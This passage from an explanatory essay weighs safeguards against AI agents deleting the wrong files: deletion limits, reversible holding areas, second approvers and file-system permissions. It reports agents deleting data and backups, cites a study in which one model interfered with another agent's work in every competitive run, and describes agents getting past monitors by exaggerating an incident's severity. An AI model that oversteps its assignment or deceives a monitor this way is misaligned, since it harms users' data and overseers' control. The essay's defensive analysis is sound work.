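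The number of files can also reveal an error. That script deleted more than seven times as many files as it should have. A developer might not have noticed the total, but a program could have compared it with a limit set in advance and stopped the deletion. This check requires a rough idea of the right number, and it wouldn't prevent the loss of a single irreplaceable folder.

### Making the deletion reversible

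The agent could move the backups to a holding area on another disk and delete them a month later, instead of deleting them immediately. When a wrong deletion lost 5,000, the agent had to be 99.98% sure before acting without asking. Suppose that having to restore the files from the holding area counts as a loss of only 5, and that moving them helps the user as much as deleting them. The agent then needs to be only 80% sure. If it is 90% sure, it should move the files without asking, which is worth 8.5 on average, compared with 8 for asking.

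This works only if the files can be restored. If there is a 1% chance that they can't, the average loss from a mistake rises from 5 to about 55, and the threshold goes back up to 98%. Restoration might fail because the agent can also delete files in the holding area. Baude's files survived because, as Cross points out, Dropbox's version history was outside Claude's reach. The developer's Git history was on the same computer as the files and was lost with them, and the PocketOS agent reportedly deleted the backups along with the live data.

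The hold also has to last until someone is likely to notice the loss. A month may be enough for a syllabus in daily use, but people may not look for the tax records until the next audit. A holding area cannot bring back a confidential file the agent has sent to someone.

### Asking a second person

A second approver is most useful when they know something the user doesn't. For the retired machine's folder, that would be its owner, who can say whether another copy exists and whether anyone still needs it. A colleague who sees only the agent's summary has little to add, and a second developer would probably also have approved clearing out the mirror.

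Requiring a second approval doesn't make up for inattention either. In Anthropic's test of approval requests, testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If two people were that inattentive and decided independently, at least one would refuse about 25% of dangerous commands. The true figure could be lower, since each might assume that the other had checked. An operator would do better to reserve second approvals for the few deletions that nobody can reverse, and to send each one to someone with a reason to care about the files.

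### Permissions the agent can't override

The previous safeguards mostly rely on someone noticing a mistake or on the agent following the procedure. An operator can instead limit what the agent can do. Cross recommends giving an agent write access only to the files its task requires, and enforcing this through the file system instead of the prompt. The developer's agent needed to read the originals to copy them, but not to change them. If its account had been given read-only access to those files, the file system would have blocked the deletion, wherever the pointers led. This restriction also stays in force if the agent loses track of an instruction partway through a long job.

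Such narrow permissions are harder to maintain when many agents share a system. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) argues that organisations can't reissue permissions for every task, because roles change slowly while assignments may change every hour. An agent's account will therefore usually allow more than the agent has been asked to do. Kanchi studied this gap in simulations where two agents used the same system. Each had a written assignment covering only its own work but could technically alter the other's work.

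In a simulation of software releases that varied incentives and information, none of the three models touched another agent's work when the list of possible actions left that option out, even though the tool for it was still available. When the option was listed, the payoff was spelled out and the agents were competing, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in all 52 runs. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 refused the same opportunity in all 100 runs. An operator might therefore prevent some mistakes by showing an agent only the folders that belong to its task, though the result comes from artificial competitions and may not carry over to a clean-up job.

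Kanchi then tested two forms of enforcement in a simulation where each agent had to resolve a security incident before a deadline. One, a reference monitor, was a fixed program that compared each action with the record of assignments. The other was a language model that judged each action before it ran. Both blocked every attempt by one agent to alter the other's incident. Avoidable missed deadlines fell from 14 or 15 in 40 runs to at most 1.

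A reference monitor can handle changing assignments because an operator can update its record of allowed actions without reissuing permissions. For the backups, the record could allow the agent only to delete nightly copies, and only for the next hour. But someone has to keep the record accurate, and a user who approved the wrong folder would put the same mistake into it.

Neither form of enforcement detected a subtler kind of harm, which an agent could cause while staying within its assignment. The agents needed the same resource, which went to whichever incident was more severe, so one agent could delay the other by exaggerating the severity of its own incident. A similar problem would arise with the backups if someone had once saved tax records among the nightly copies. The agent has permission to delete everything in that folder, and a rule about folders would not detect that the tax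 records are there.
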